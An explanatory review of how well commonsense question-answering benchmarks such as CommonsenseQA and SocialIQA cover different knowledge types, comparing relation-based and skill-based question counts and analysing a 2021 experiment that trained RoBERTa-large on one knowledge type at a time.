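# How well commonsense question-answering benchmarks cover the kinds of reasoning they are meant to test

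## Knowledge types, benchmarks and two kinds of gap

Commonsense question-answering benchmarks are sets of questions about everyday life that researchers use to measure how much ordinary human knowledge a computer program has. Two of the best known are CommonsenseQA (2018), whose questions cover places, causes and purposes, and SocialIQA (2019), whose questions cover people's motives and feelings. The program receives a single score, the percentage of questions it answered correctly. But everyday knowledge comes in many kinds, and someone who knows where people keep butter may not know why a colleague has stopped speaking to him. The score doesn't show which kinds of knowledge the questions required, or how often they required each one.

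### What people know and seldom write down

*Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge* (Ilievski, Oltramari and colleagues, 2021) defines commonsense knowledge as information that people typically have and that helps them make sense of everyday situations. People leave most of it unsaid. The philosopher Paul Grice held that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, so they tend to leave out what the listener already knows.

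Gordon and Van Durme (2013) measured the effect in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* and called it reporting bias. How often something is mentioned in text is a poor guide to how often it happens. In roughly a trillion words from the web, "murdered" occurred about 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" was about fifteen times as common as "was on time". Their program extracted the fact that a person may have eyes nearly a million times, and the fact that a person may have a spleen fewer than 1,600 times. Some facts are rarely written down at all. One of their examples is that "above" and "below" exclude each other, which children learn along with the words and have no reason to state.

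This matters for the language models now tested on these benchmarks, because they learn by predicting words in very large collections of text. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), models correctly rate impossible events as improbable, since such events barely appear in their training text. Telling likely events from unlikely ones is harder, because writers skip the likely ones and dwell on the odd ones. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models such as GPT-3 for the typical colours of objects, and their results suggest that very large models overcome some of the bias. A given model may or may not lack a fact that people rarely write down, so each model has to be tested.

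### Triples and knowledge graphs

Researchers write such knowledge as triples so that a program can use it. A triple stores a fact as two concepts and the relation that links them, as in (butter, AtLocation, refrigerator). Because one concept can appear in many triples, a large collection of them forms a knowledge graph, in which concepts are points and relations are the lines between them.

The butter triple comes from ConceptNet, which Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016), in *ConceptNet 5.5*, assembled from volunteers' contributions, online games, dictionaries and other collections. It holds more than 21 million links between words and phrases. The project's reference page, ConceptNet's *Relations* (2019), lists 34 relations with examples. (Its definition of AtLocation has the two ends the wrong way round, but the butter example shows the intended order.)

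ConceptNet deals mainly with things and concepts, while a second knowledge graph, ATOMIC, deals with events and the people in them. For *ATOMIC*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) took about 24,000 short event phrases and paid online workers to write down the likely causes and effects of each event and how the people involved would feel. They asked people instead of mining text because of reporting bias. One of the 877,000 triples is (PersonX pays PersonY a compliment, xIntent, PersonX wanted to be nice). The "x" marks facts about PersonX and an "o" marks facts about others, so the same event has an oWant triple in which PersonY wants to return the compliment.

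### The thirteen knowledge types

A knowledge type is a class of everyday knowledge, such as knowledge about space or about parts and wholes. Ilievski and colleagues call it a "dimension". They surveyed 20 sources, including ConceptNet, ATOMIC, the lexical database WordNet, Roget's thesaurus and collections of annotated images, and sorted the relations in them by hand into 13 types.

| Knowledge type | What the facts are about | Example |
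|---|---|---|
| lexical | word forms and word origins | "slept" is a form of "sleep" |
| similarity | same or nearly the same meaning | sunlight and sunshine |
| distinctness | what is not the same as what | hot and cold |
| taxonomic | kinds and their subkinds | a car is a vehicle |
| part-whole | parts, members, materials | a gearshift is part of a car |
| spatial | where things are | butter is in the refrigerator |
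| creation | who or what makes a thing | baking makes a cake |
| utility | uses and abilities | a knife can cut |
| desire/goal | what people want, why they act | people compete because they want to win |
| quality | properties of things and people | ice is cold |
| comparative | how two things measure up | a lion is larger than a hyena |
| temporal | order, causes, prerequisites | exercise makes people sweat |
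| relational-other | a link of no definite kind | food has something to do with refrigerators |

The sorting uses only each fact's relation, which makes some placements odd. ATOMIC's nine relations fall into three types. Intentions and wants go to desire/goal, descriptions of a person go to quality, and the rest, including emotional reactions, go to temporal. The fact that PersonY feels flattered by a compliment therefore counts as temporal knowledge, because the feeling comes after the compliment. All AtLocation facts count as spatial, even though (Boston, AtLocation, Massachusetts) could just as well be part-whole, an overlap that Ilievski and colleagues acknowledge.

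The list is also limited by the relations in its 20 sources, so a kind of everyday knowledge with no relation in any of them has no row of its own. Such knowledge may fall under relational-other, which includes about two million ConceptNet facts, more than half of that graph's total in the study. Comparative knowledge comes only from WebChild, which is not in the study's merged knowledge graph, so the experiments cover 12 types. The paper's closing summary also lists 12 types, but it omits taxonomic instead of comparative, which looks like a mistake.

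The clearest examples of distinctness are opposites, such as hot and cold, which ConceptNet stores under the relation Antonym. According to ConceptNet's reference page, two concepts must be quite alike before people think of them as opposites; hot and cold are both temperatures. A weaker relation, DistinctFrom, covers different members of one set, such as red and blue or August and September. Wikidata, the fact collection behind Wikipedia, adds pairs that people might confuse, such as food safety (whether food will make you ill) and food security (whether people have enough to eat). In all of these pairs, the two things are similar enough that knowing the difference is useful, whereas knowing that a shoe is different from a Tuesday is not.

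Most stored distinctness facts are antonyms. Roget's thesaurus supplies about 381,000 distinctness facts, all of them antonyms, compared with 22,000 in ConceptNet and 7,000 in the commonsense part of Wikidata. Facts that distinguish similar, easily confused concepts are a small minority, though they are arguably more useful.

### What the questions look like

Both benchmarks are multiple choice, so the program picks an answer from a fixed set of options. In a sample question from *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018), the program must choose where on a river you could hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. The options are waterfall, bridge, valley, pebble and mountain.

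The correct answer is waterfall, and the other four options are distractors, or wrong answers. Much of what a question tests depends on its distractors. Bridges and valleys are also associated with rivers, because crowd workers wrote the questions from ConceptNet triples that share a relation. A program that merely associates words with "river" therefore gets little help, and has to pick out the place where water comes down from above. If the distractors were sofa, violin and Tuesday, the same question would test hardly anything.

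SocialIQA puts a short scene before each question and offers three options. In an example from *SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019), Alex has just spilled freshly made food all over the floor, and the question is what Alex will want to do next: taste the food, mop up, or run around in the mess. The scenes and question forms come from ATOMIC. Some distractors are correct answers to a different question about the same scene. For instance, having slippery hands is a sensible answer to what happened before the spill, but not to what Alex will want to do next.

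Pure guessing earns 20% on CommonsenseQA and 33% on SocialIQA. People score about 89% on CommonsenseQA and between 84% and 87% on SocialIQA.

A model trained on thousands of a benchmark's own questions before the test may learn the question writers' habits along with the knowledge. In zero-shot testing, the model has not been trained on that benchmark's questions, though it may have had other training. Ilievski and colleagues trained a model on one knowledge type at a time and then tested it zero-shot on both benchmarks. They trained it on synthetic questions, which are multiple-choice questions that a program makes automatically from triples. The butter triple might become "Butter can be found in the...", with refrigerator as the answer and two distractors taken from other triples. The gain for a knowledge type is the rise in benchmark score after such training, in percentage points; the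 study calls it "impact". The prior accuracy for a type is the model's score on synthetic questions of that type before any training on them.

Interpreting a gain requires knowing the type's coverage, meaning the share of the benchmark's questions that need it, but this information is seldom available. Santos, Gordon and colleagues (2020) looked for it in seven benchmarks in *Exploring and Analyzing Machine Commonsense Benchmarks* and found little. Only CycIC labelled each question with the category of reasoning it requires, so there was no easy way to find out, for example, which benchmarks test reasoning about time.

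The two substitutes are a source label, which is the relation in the triple that somebody used to write the question, and a skill label, which is a person's judgement of what knowledge the question needs. The two labels can disagree. For example, the river question has the source label AtLocation, but a reader might well say that answering it requires knowing how water falls and what a cup is for.

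### Two gaps behind one number

An evaluation gap is a knowledge type that matters but that the benchmarks hardly test. A model gap is a knowledge type that the model lacks or cannot use. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between "benchmark gaps" and "model gaps". An evaluation gap calls for new questions, while a model gap calls for a better model.

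An evaluation gap damages what psychologists who design tests have long called content validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) explains that a test has content validity if its tasks represent all the important aspects of the thing it measures. The paper reviews 445 language-model benchmarks, finds that 61% aimed at an ability with several components, and advises measuring each component separately. Repeating a test does not expose the gap because, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out, a benchmark can return the same score every time while systematically leaving out part of its subject.

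Deciding what "matters" in the definition of an evaluation gap is a judgement that depends on the benchmark's purpose. It would be fair to criticise a benchmark of general common sense for having no questions about gearshifts, but unfair to criticise SocialIQA for this.

Both gaps can lie behind a small gain, as an invented case shows. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and a model answers 600 correctly. Researchers train it on part-whole triples, and it now answers 610 correctly, a gain of one percentage point. Here are three histories that would produce exactly this result, on the assumption that the training changes nothing on the other questions:

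| What happened | Questions that need part-whole knowledge | Right before training | Right after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark hardly asks | 20 | 10 | 20 | 1 point |
| The model hardly learns | 300 | 150 | 160 | 1 point |
| The model already knew | 300 | 290 | 300 | 1 point |

When training works perfectly but the benchmark has almost no questions about parts and wholes to show the improvement, the gap is in the evaluation, provided part-whole knowledge matters for this benchmark. When the benchmark has many such questions and the model still fails nearly half of them after training, the gap is in the model, or the training material was too poor to close it. When the model already had this knowledge before training, neither the model nor the benchmark has a significant gap.

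The arithmetic behind the table is short. Write c for the coverage of the type, a₀ and a₁ for the model's accuracy before and after training on the questions that need it, and b₀ and b₁ for its accuracy on all the others. Then

gain = 100 × [c × (a₁ − a₀) + (1 − c) × (b₁ − b₀)].

The first product is small if c is small or if the improvement from a₀ to a₁ is small. The second product reflects improvement on questions that do not need the type. The table sets it to zero, but it may not be zero in a real experiment, because training on any multiple-choice questions might teach a model something about answering them. The gain alone is not enough to determine the five unknowns on the right side of the equation.

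Ilievski and colleagues nevertheless drew a conclusion about c from their gains. They suggested that a knowledge type that consistently contributes little can point to a gap in current evaluation, and named distinctness and spatial knowledge as likely cases. They also suggested that some gains were small because the model had learned the material before the experiment. Each explanation fits some knowledge types, but a small gain alone does not show which one applies, so it cannot distinguish an evaluation gap from a model gap or from no gap.

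## CommonsenseQA: counting questions by relation and by skill

The simplest way to find a benchmark's coverage is to go through its questions, note what each one needs, and add up. No model has to take part. CommonsenseQA is the best-documented case, because Talmor and colleagues published two counts of it. They reported the source labels of all 12,247 questions, and they gave skill labels to a sample of 100. The counts roughly agree about location and cause and disagree badly about parts and classes. Most of the disagreement goes back to how the questions came about. (The released version has 12,102 questions, according to TAU NLP, the Tel Aviv University group that hosts it, but the published percentages refer to the 12,247.)

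### From triples to questions

Talmor and colleagues started from ConceptNet and removed most of its triples. They dropped very general relations, such as RelatedTo, and relations that language researchers had already studied heavily, such as IsA, which left 22 relations. They also dropped triples in which a concept was longer than four words or not in English, or in which the two concepts were spelled almost the same. In the end, 236,208 triples remained.

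CommonsenseQA excluded two ConceptNet relations before anyone wrote a question: IsA, the plainest taxonomic relation, and RelatedTo, which supplies most of the relational-other facts. This left almost no taxonomic or relational-other knowledge in the source labels. The labels also had no comparative knowledge, because ConceptNet lacks it.

The next step grouped the triples in threes to form question sets, each with one question concept, one relation and three answer concepts. For the river question, these were river, AtLocation, and waterfall, bridge and valley. The grouping produced about 43,000 sets from 130,000 triples, and some 45% of the triples that remained before this step dropped out. A concept could enter only if it had three answers under the same relation. This favours relations with many answers, since a cup can be in a dozen places but most words have only one or two good opposites.

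This may be why the benchmark has so many questions about places. Nearly half of its questions came from AtLocation, although Ilievski and colleagues count only about 28,000 spatial facts in ConceptNet, compared with 71,000 temporal and 69,000 utility facts. The explanation is still a guess, because Talmor and colleagues do not report the mix of relations after each step or how they chose the about 5,400 sets that became questions.

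Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then wrote the questions. Each worker saw the question concept and the three answer concepts, but not the relation, and wrote one question for each answer concept. Each question had to mention the question concept and fit only one of the three answers. Workers were instructed to avoid giveaway words, such as "open" when the answer was "door".

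This step matters most for coverage, because it guarantees that the source relation alone is never enough to answer the question. The worker had to add other knowledge that separates the three answers, and nobody recorded what it was. Ten of the 122 workers wrote more than 85% of the questions, so their habits account for much of what CommonsenseQA tests.

Each worker also added two distractors, one chosen from the other ConceptNet concepts with the same relation to the question concept and one invented. Four of the five options therefore share the source relation, but the invented one may not. TAU NLP's *CommonsenseQA LeaderBoard* warns that a model with access to ConceptNet may be able to spot the invented option, which would leave it only four options to choose from.

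Finally, two other workers tried to answer each question, and it was kept if at least one of them got it right. This removed 15% of the questions. The benchmark contains 12,247 of the 16,242 questions that workers wrote.

### The count by source label

The ten most common relations account for 96% of the questions. The table below assigns relations to knowledge types as Ilievski and colleagues do, and its examples paraphrase questions that Talmor and colleagues give for each relation.

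| Relation | Share of questions | Knowledge type | A question written from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtLocation | 47.3% | spatial | where one would not want a fox (hen house) |
| Causes | 17.3% | temporal | what one hopes for from seeing a play (being entertained) |
| CapableOf | 9.4% | utility | why put flowers near dirty gym socks (smell good) |
| Antonym | 8.5% | distinctness | what might make up for a terrible flight (first class) |
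| HasSubevent | 3.6% | temporal | how a person begins to attract another (kiss) |
| HasPrerequisite | 3.3% | temporal | what to do before a tilted drink spills (open mouth) |
| CausesDesire | 2.1% | desire/goal | what parents suggest to bored children (read book) |
| Desires | 1.7% | desire/goal | what people want to feel at home (comfortable) |
| PartOf | 1.6% | part-whole | what to wear against a cannon (body armor) |
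| HasProperty | 1.2% | quality | a reason to pay the television bill (legal) |

By type, 47.3% of the questions are spatial and 24.2% are temporal, and no other type reaches 10%. About 5,800 questions come from AtLocation, 196 from PartOf and 147 from HasProperty. The other 12 relations account for the remaining 4%. UsedFor, the relation for what things are for, is not among the top ten.

By these figures, CommonsenseQA seems to be mostly about places, with some causes and almost nothing about parts or properties, but the examples give reason to doubt this. Three of the options in the Antonym question, "first class", "reputable" and "propitious", are opposites of "bad", which is presumably where the question came from. But the question asks how an airline might compensate an unhappy passenger, and answering it doesn't require knowing about opposites. Similarly, the cannon question has the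 source label PartOf but is about protection.

### The count by skill label

For the second count, Talmor and colleagues randomly sampled 100 questions from the development set, which researchers use to check models before the final test. For each question, they drew a small diagram linking the concepts in the question, and sometimes unstated concepts, to the answer. They labelled each link with the skill a person would use. Questions needed 1.75 skills on average.

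With only 100 questions, each share has a wide margin of error. If p is the share in the sample and n the number of questions, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For spatial skills, p is 0.41 and n is 100, so the margin is 9.6 percentage points either way. The formula fails for rare skills such as preconditions, at 3%, where it gives a lower limit below zero. The ranges in the table therefore use Wilson's interval, a corrected version that always stays between 0% and 100%.

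| Skill | Meaning | Share of sample | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | A appears near B | 41% | 32–51% |
| Cause and effect | A causes B | 23% | 16–32% |
| Has parts | A contains B as a part | 23% | 16–32% |
| Purpose | A is the purpose of B | 18% | 12–27% |
| Is member of | A belongs to the larger class B | 17% | 11–26% |
| Social | convention links A and B | 15% | 9–23% |
| Activity | people do A in the context of B | 8% | 4–15% |
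| Definition | A defines B | 6% | 3–12% |
| Preconditions | A must hold for B to happen | 3% | 1–8% |

The ranges show which disagreements are real and which are doubtful. The spatial share is 41% in the sample and 47.3% among the source labels, but 47.3% lies inside the range, so the sample gives no good reason to think that the two differ. The same is true of cause and effect, which makes up 23% of the sample and 17.3% of the source labels.

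The relation counts understate how often questions need knowledge of parts and classes. PartOf supplied 1.6% of the questions, and even if every question from the 12 minor relations were also about parts, the total would be 5.6%, far below the bottom of the range for "has parts". Talmor and colleagues removed IsA at the start, but about one sampled question in six still needed knowledge of class membership. Removing a relation from the source does not keep the corresponding knowledge out of the questions, because people use it to get from one concept to another.

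A sample of 100 questions is least reliable for rare skills. Preconditions appeared three times in the sample, which is consistent with about 130 to 1,000 questions in the whole benchmark. If 1% of the questions (about 120) need some skill, the chance that a sample of 100 contains none of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Evaluation gaps are question types that are rare or missing, so a sample this small is poorly suited to finding them.

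A small labelled sample is enough to show large differences. Ashida and Sugawara (2022), in *Possible Stories*, labelled 70 questions from each of three benchmarks for counterfactual reasoning, meaning reasoning about what would follow if things were otherwise. They found it in 68.6% of the questions from their own benchmark, 4.3% of those from CosmosQA and 2.9% of those from RACE. Sampling error can't plausibly explain the gap between 68.6% and 4.3%, but CosmosQA and RACE differ by only one question, which is too small a difference to be meaningful.

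### How far to trust the labellers

Besides sampling error, labellers may disagree about which skills a question needs. The skill categories are adapted from those that LoBue and Yates (2011), in *Types of Common-Sense Knowledge Needed for Recognizing Textual Entailment*, drew up for a different task, deciding whether one text follows from another. Five students sorted the pieces of knowledge used in that task into 20 categories. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.68 overall, 0.88 for "has parts" and only 0.27 for knowledge that depends on a culture or situation, a category close to the one Talmor and colleagues call "social".

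If that pattern carries over, the 23% for parts is fairly reliable and the 15% for social knowledge is uncertain. But it may not carry over, because Talmor and colleagues changed some of the categories. For example, "is member of" meant belonging to an organisation in the 2011 list (a minister is part of the government) but means belonging to a class in CommonsenseQA. They also give no agreement figure of their own. And the students had an easier task, because one of the researchers had already written out each piece of knowledge for them. Anyone labelling a CommonsenseQA question must also decide which pieces of knowledge it requires.

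That decision depends on what the labeller can see. *SkillEval* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model named the skills that test questions require. When the model labelled the questions twice without seeing the solutions, the two sets of labels overlapped by 0.73, on a scale where 1 means identical wording. When it could also see the solutions, the overlap with the question-only labels fell to 0.37. These were a model's labels on other benchmarks, so the numbers do not carry over directly to CommonsenseQA. But the CommonsenseQA diagrams all lead to the correct answer, so whoever drew them already knew it. A person who answers by ruling out the other four options may use different knowledge.

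The nine shares add up to 154%, but an average of 1.75 skills per question should give 175%. Perhaps some questions use one skill twice, or the published list leaves out a few rare skills.

### Why the two counts disagree

Talmor and colleagues give the example "What do audiences clap for?" It came from an AtLocation triple, so it counts as spatial by source label, although it asks about a social convention. The worker saw a pair of words but not the relation between them, and could ask about any connection.

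The near agreement on spatial knowledge, 47.3% and 41%, may be partly coincidence. Human labeling moves questions like the one about audiences out of the spatial group and can move questions from other relations into it, so the totals could be close even if many individual questions were classified differently. Checking this would require both labels for each question, but the published tables give only the totals.

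Each question has exactly one source label but may have several skill labels, so the source shares add up to 100% while the skill shares can add up to more. Even if workers had always written about the relation behind the triple, the skill shares would be higher on average, because answering each question also requires whatever distinguishes the right answer from the two other answer concepts.

*RiddleSense* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used a third method, which needs no human labeller. It finds the concepts mentioned in each CommonsenseQA question and traces the shortest path through ConceptNet from each concept to the answer. Only 14.0% of the paths were direct links, and 41.5% took three steps. AtLocation was the most common direct link, at 4.8% of all paths. This is far below 47.3%, but the method counts paths rather than questions, and a question that mentions several concepts has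 several paths.

Lin and colleagues treat the paths as a stand-in for chains of reasoning, which is generous because many of the most common paths consist of vague RelatedTo links. Still, the result supports the view that the triple behind a question is usually a small part of what connects the question to its answer.

The skill labels come closer to measuring coverage, because the source labels record where a question came from rather than the skill it tests. The source labels have no sampling error, since they exist for every question. But where the two conflict, as they do on parts, the skill labels on 100 questions are better evidence than the source labels on all 12,247.

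### Choosing the mix in advance

A benchmark's makers can also set the mix of questions beforehand. *CommonsenseQA 2.0* (Talmor, Yoran and colleagues, 2022), the successor benchmark, turned question writing into a game. A player writes a yes/no question and earns points if an AI model gets it wrong. The game also suggests a topic, such as "playing card", and a relational prompt, such as "is capable of", and gives extra points for using them. One player combined these two into the claim that a playing card is capable of cutting soft cheese.

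The resulting distribution is much flatter. There are 33 relational prompts, and players used the one they were given in 85.6% of the 14,343 questions. The most common prompt appears in about 6% of questions, whereas AtLocation supplied 47.3% of the earlier benchmark. "Can" appears in 5.9%, "cannot" in 5.7% and "part of" in 4.9%. Prompts that compare sizes, such as "larger than", account for 8.9%, so the test now regularly covers comparative knowledge, which the first benchmark's source labels could not include.

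None of the 33 prompts in CommonsenseQA 2.0 is about location, the largest class in the original CommonsenseQA. An even spread of questions across the prompts therefore doesn't show that the benchmark covers every important relation. Players did write some questions about places, such as whether Washington DC lies further south than Washington State, but that example is listed under "long-tail knowledge" (obscure facts) because the skill categories have no spatial entry either. The annotators focused on what was frequent in the questions, which is a reasonable way to describe a benchmark but is unlikely to reveal its gaps.

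Although the question writers were shown the relation, the counts by relation and by skill do not match. Prompts about capability appear in 14.9% of the questions, but annotators judged that 24.5% of a sample of 110 needed knowledge of what things can do. Size prompts appear in 8.9% of the questions, while 16.4% of the sample needed comparison skills. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain either difference.

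SocialIQA ties its questions much more closely to a knowledge graph. Sap, Rashkin and colleagues automatically generated question templates from ATOMIC's nine relations. A worker received an event and a template, expanded the event into a short scene, and edited the question if it needed to be more specific. The wording of a question therefore usually shows which relation it came from. For example, "What will Kai want to do next?" can only be about wants. Ilievski and colleagues later recovered the relation from the wording for more than 99% of the development questions.

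The published shares are 29% for wants, 21% for emotional reactions, 15% for descriptions of a person and 12% for motivations, which leaves about 23% for effects and what someone needed to do beforehand. Grouped by knowledge type, wants and motivations make up 41% desire/goal, and descriptions make up 15% quality. The remaining 44% or so is temporal, because the sorting counts emotional reactions as temporal. By source label, the makers chose to include no questions from the other ten types.

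Even with templates this strict, the label describes a question's form better than it describes everything needed to answer it. In one SocialIQA question, Jesse goes to Addison's house to walk the dog, and the model must choose what Jesse had to do first, which is to get a key. The question is labeled temporal, but answering it also requires knowing that people lock their houses and that keys open them.

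### What counting cannot show

The counts so far rest on the assumption that each question tests common sense. Do, Li and colleagues (2024) checked this in *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* by annotating questions from both versions of CommonsenseQA. They found that a large portion did not concern commonsense knowledge, and that language models did worse on the commonsense questions. A type's share of all the questions can therefore understate its share of those that test commonsense knowledge.

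A skill label also assumes that the official answer is right. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, sampled 125 questions each from CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA and asked people to rate every answer option on its own. In 22.4% of the questions from each benchmark, the highest-rated option was not the official answer. Ambiguity was among the most common causes. CommonsenseQA's original check would let many ambiguous questions through, because it required only one of two workers to pick the official answer. If two answers are equally good and both workers choose between them at random, there is a 75% chance that at least one picks the official answer. For such a question, a skill label describes the reasoning behind only one of several defensible answers, and a model that reasons its way to another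 is marked wrong even though it has the relevant knowledge.

Some questions can also be answered from the answer options alone. On SocialIQA, a BERT-large model trained on the benchmark reached 45.5% accuracy when it saw only the options, compared with 33% for random guessing.

Counts also don't measure difficulty. Talmor and colleagues replaced the carefully chosen distractors in CommonsenseQA with random ConceptNet concepts and left the questions unchanged. The accuracy of BERT-large, trained on the benchmark, rose from 55.9% to 92.3%. A count by source label would be the same for both versions, although the original is a serious test for that model and the altered one is nearly trivial.

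In the formula for the gain from training on one knowledge type, counting questions gives an estimate of c, the coverage, but not of a model's accuracy before or after training. For example, about 23% of CommonsenseQA questions seem to need knowledge of parts, but only an experiment on a given model can show whether it already answers them correctly or could learn to.

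## The 2021 experiment that trained a model on one knowledge type at a time

Ilievski and colleagues trained a model on each of twelve knowledge types separately, starting from the same original model each time. They used the training method from *Knowledge-driven Data Construction for Zero-shot Evaluation in Commonsense Question Answering* (Ma, Ilievski and colleagues, 2020). The size of a gain depends on the details of this method as well as on the knowledge.

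### From a triple to a question

For example, a template for UsedFor turns the triple (losing weight, UsedFor, being healthier) into the sentence "losing weight is for being healthier". The program removes the last concept, which becomes the correct answer, and uses the remaining "losing weight is for" as the question. It skips triples whose two concepts share a word, since the question would then reveal the answer.

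For triples from ATOMIC, the program replaces PersonX with a name. One question reads "Robin takes the fifth. As a result, Robin wanted to", and the answer is to withhold information. Taking the fifth means using the American constitutional right not to testify against oneself. For the other graphs, the program drops rare concepts and any that start with a capital letter, which removes most names of people and places.

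Each question also needs two distractors. The program picks them at random from the last concepts of other triples, under three rules:

- The other triple must have the same relation, so that the distractor could fill the same slot. This rules out (gaining weight, CausesDesire, change appearance).
- The first concepts of the two triples must not share a content word. This rules out (losing weight, UsedFor, feeling better).
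- The distractor must not be a correct answer according to the graph. Because the graph lists "feeling better" as a use of losing weight, the program rejects it even when it comes from a triple about relaxing.

In the example, the program ended up with "embedded software" and "buying things in store". The right answer is obvious to a person.

The rule about correct answers is reliable only where the graph is complete. One generated question begins "A person can" and offers "cost several thousand dollars", "expressing boredom" and "check snow level", and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that all three are valid. When five researchers answered 50 questions from ATOMIC and 50 from the other graphs, they chose the official answer 78.0% of the time for ATOMIC and 80.7% for the others.

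These flaws affect training. In *QADYNAMICS*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023) tracked a model's confidence in each option during training. They removed the easiest distractor from each question and discarded questions whose official answer looked wrong or whose distractor looked right. A newer model, DeBERTa-v3-large, averaged 76.0% on five commonsense benchmarks after training on a selected third of the questions and 73.0% after training on all of them.

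### How the model chooses and learns

The 2021 study used RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019 that is small by current standards. RoBERTa learned language by guessing hidden words in ordinary text, and the method uses this skill to score answers. It joins the question and one option into a single text, hides one word at a time, and records how probable RoBERTa finds the hidden word given all the others. The score is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities:

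S(T) = (1/n) × [log P(t₁ | the rest) + … + log P(tₙ | the rest)].

Here T is the text with the option in it, and t₁ to tₙ are its n tokens (words or pieces of words). Log probabilities are never above zero, so a score closer to zero means a more natural text. The model chooses the option with the highest score.

The original paper puts a minus sign before this score and predicts the option with the lowest value, but its training formula makes sense only if higher is better. Taken literally, the two would train the model to prefer wrong answers. This must be a notation error, since the trained models improved by around twenty points. Shi and colleagues repeat the same pair of formulas, as do Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2022) in *Modularized Transfer Learning with Multiple Knowledge Graphs for Zero-shot Commonsense Reasoning*. *A Study of Zero-shot Adaptation with Commonsense Knowledge* (Zhang,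 Ilievski and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by some of the original researchers, fixes the inconsistency by predicting the option with the highest score, and the formulas here do the same.

Training reduces a quantity called the marginal ranking loss:

L = (1/m) × Σ max(0, η − S_y + S_i), summed over the distractors i.

The number of options, m, is three. S_y is the score of the correct answer and S_i is the score of a distractor. The margin η, set to 1.0, is how much higher the correct answer should score than each distractor.

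Suppose RoBERTa gives "being healthier", the correct answer, a score of −2.0, "embedded software" −4.5 and "buying things in store" −2.6 (the numbers are invented). The correct answer leads "embedded software" by 2.5, more than the margin, so that distractor adds nothing to the loss. It leads "buying things in store" by only 0.6, which is 0.4 short of the margin. The loss is 0.4 divided by 3, or about 0.13. The training program then adjusts RoBERTa slightly to widen that second lead.

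If the model already scores the correct answer to a question well above the others, the loss is zero and training on that question does not change the model. The model therefore has little to learn from a knowledge type on which it was already accurate before training.

Researchers who train a model for multiple choice usually add a new layer that starts with random values. Ma and colleagues added no such layer to RoBERTa, so they could score the model the same way before and after their training. The baselines are RoBERTa-large's scores before that training, 45.0% on CommonsenseQA and 47.3% on SocialIQA. For the test, templates turn the benchmark's questions into statements too. For example, "What will X want to do next?" becomes "as a result, X wanted to", followed by each option in turn.

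### The same facts in a different form

Before anyone compared knowledge types, Ma and colleagues found that the form of the training material could matter more than its content. They trained RoBERTa-large on the same facts in two ways. One was the multiple-choice method. In the other, the model saw only the question joined to its correct answer and had to guess hidden words. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

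| Facts from | Form of training | Gain on CommonsenseQA | Gain on SocialIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC | plain sentences | −1.2 | 6.6 |
| ATOMIC | multiple choice | 19.2 | 15.8 |
| the other graphs | plain sentences | 12.3 | 2.0 |
| the other graphs | multiple choice | 22.9 | 7.5 |

Training on ATOMIC's facts about people made the model slightly worse at CommonsenseQA when the facts were written as sentences, but far better when they were written as multiple-choice questions. Most of the 19.2 points must therefore come from practice at choosing between options, and the facts themselves add little. In the formula for the gain, the effect of this practice falls mostly in the second product, the improvement on questions that don't need the knowledge type. The model got the same practice with every knowledge type in the 2021 experiment.

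The choice of distractors also matters. When Ma and colleagues replaced the random distractors with ones as close as possible in meaning to the question, the gain from ATOMIC's facts on SocialIQA fell from 15.8 points to 4.3. They suspect that the model learned to pick the option least similar to the question, which works only on the synthetic questions. When they kept only the questions that were hard for a model, the gain from ATOMIC on CommonsenseQA fell from 19.2 points to 1.4. Many of the remaining questions were hard because a distractor was also correct. Random distractors did as well as more elaborate methods, and the 2021 study used them.

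### Twelve very unequal training sets

Ma and colleagues had selected 14 relations for the graphs other than ATOMIC. Ilievski and colleagues used every relation except RelatedTo and sorted the resulting questions by knowledge type. The relational-other set therefore contains none of ConceptNet's RelatedTo facts and relies on relations such as HasContext. The next table shows how many facts of each type the main sources contain, in thousands, and how many training questions were generated.

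| Knowledge type | ATOMIC | ConceptNet | WordNet | Wikidata (commonsense part) | Training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| taxonomic | – | 244 | 89 | 73 | 340,609 |
| temporal | 346 | 71 | – | 3 | 312,628 |
| relational-other | – | 1,969 | – | 6 | 242,759 |
| desire/goal | 244 | 20 | – | – | 194,906 |
| similarity | – | 255 | 152 | 1 | 166,575 |
| quality | 143 | 9 | – | 1 | 116,593 |
| lexical | – | 704 | 207 | 0.5 | 107,861 |
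| part-whole | – | 19 | 22 | 8 | 87,765 |
| utility | – | 69 | – | 2 | 63,862 |
| spatial | – | 28 | – | 0.5 | 21,726 |
| distinctness | – | 22 | 4 | 7 | 20,286 |
| creation | – | 0.3 | – | 0.2 | 304 |
| comparative | – | – | – | – | 0 |

The taxonomic set is about 17 times as large as the distinctness set and more than 1,100 times as large as the creation set. The researchers trained the model on each set once, except for the creation set, and updated it after every batch of 32 questions. This gave about 10,600 updates for taxonomic knowledge and about 630 for distinctness. They went through the 304 creation questions five times, which still gave only about 50 updates.

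(The fact counts and question counts don't match perfectly. Part-whole has more questions than facts, perhaps because the fact counts leave out Visual Genome, a collection of annotated images that the study also used.)

Some of these sets could have been larger. The experiment left out Roget's thesaurus, whose antonyms would have far outnumbered the facts in the distinctness set. It also left out WebChild, a graph that a program extracted from the web and that contains many duplicates and a lot of noise. WebChild has 660,000 spatial facts and 813,000 comparative ones, and its absence is why the experiment has no gain figure for comparative knowledge.

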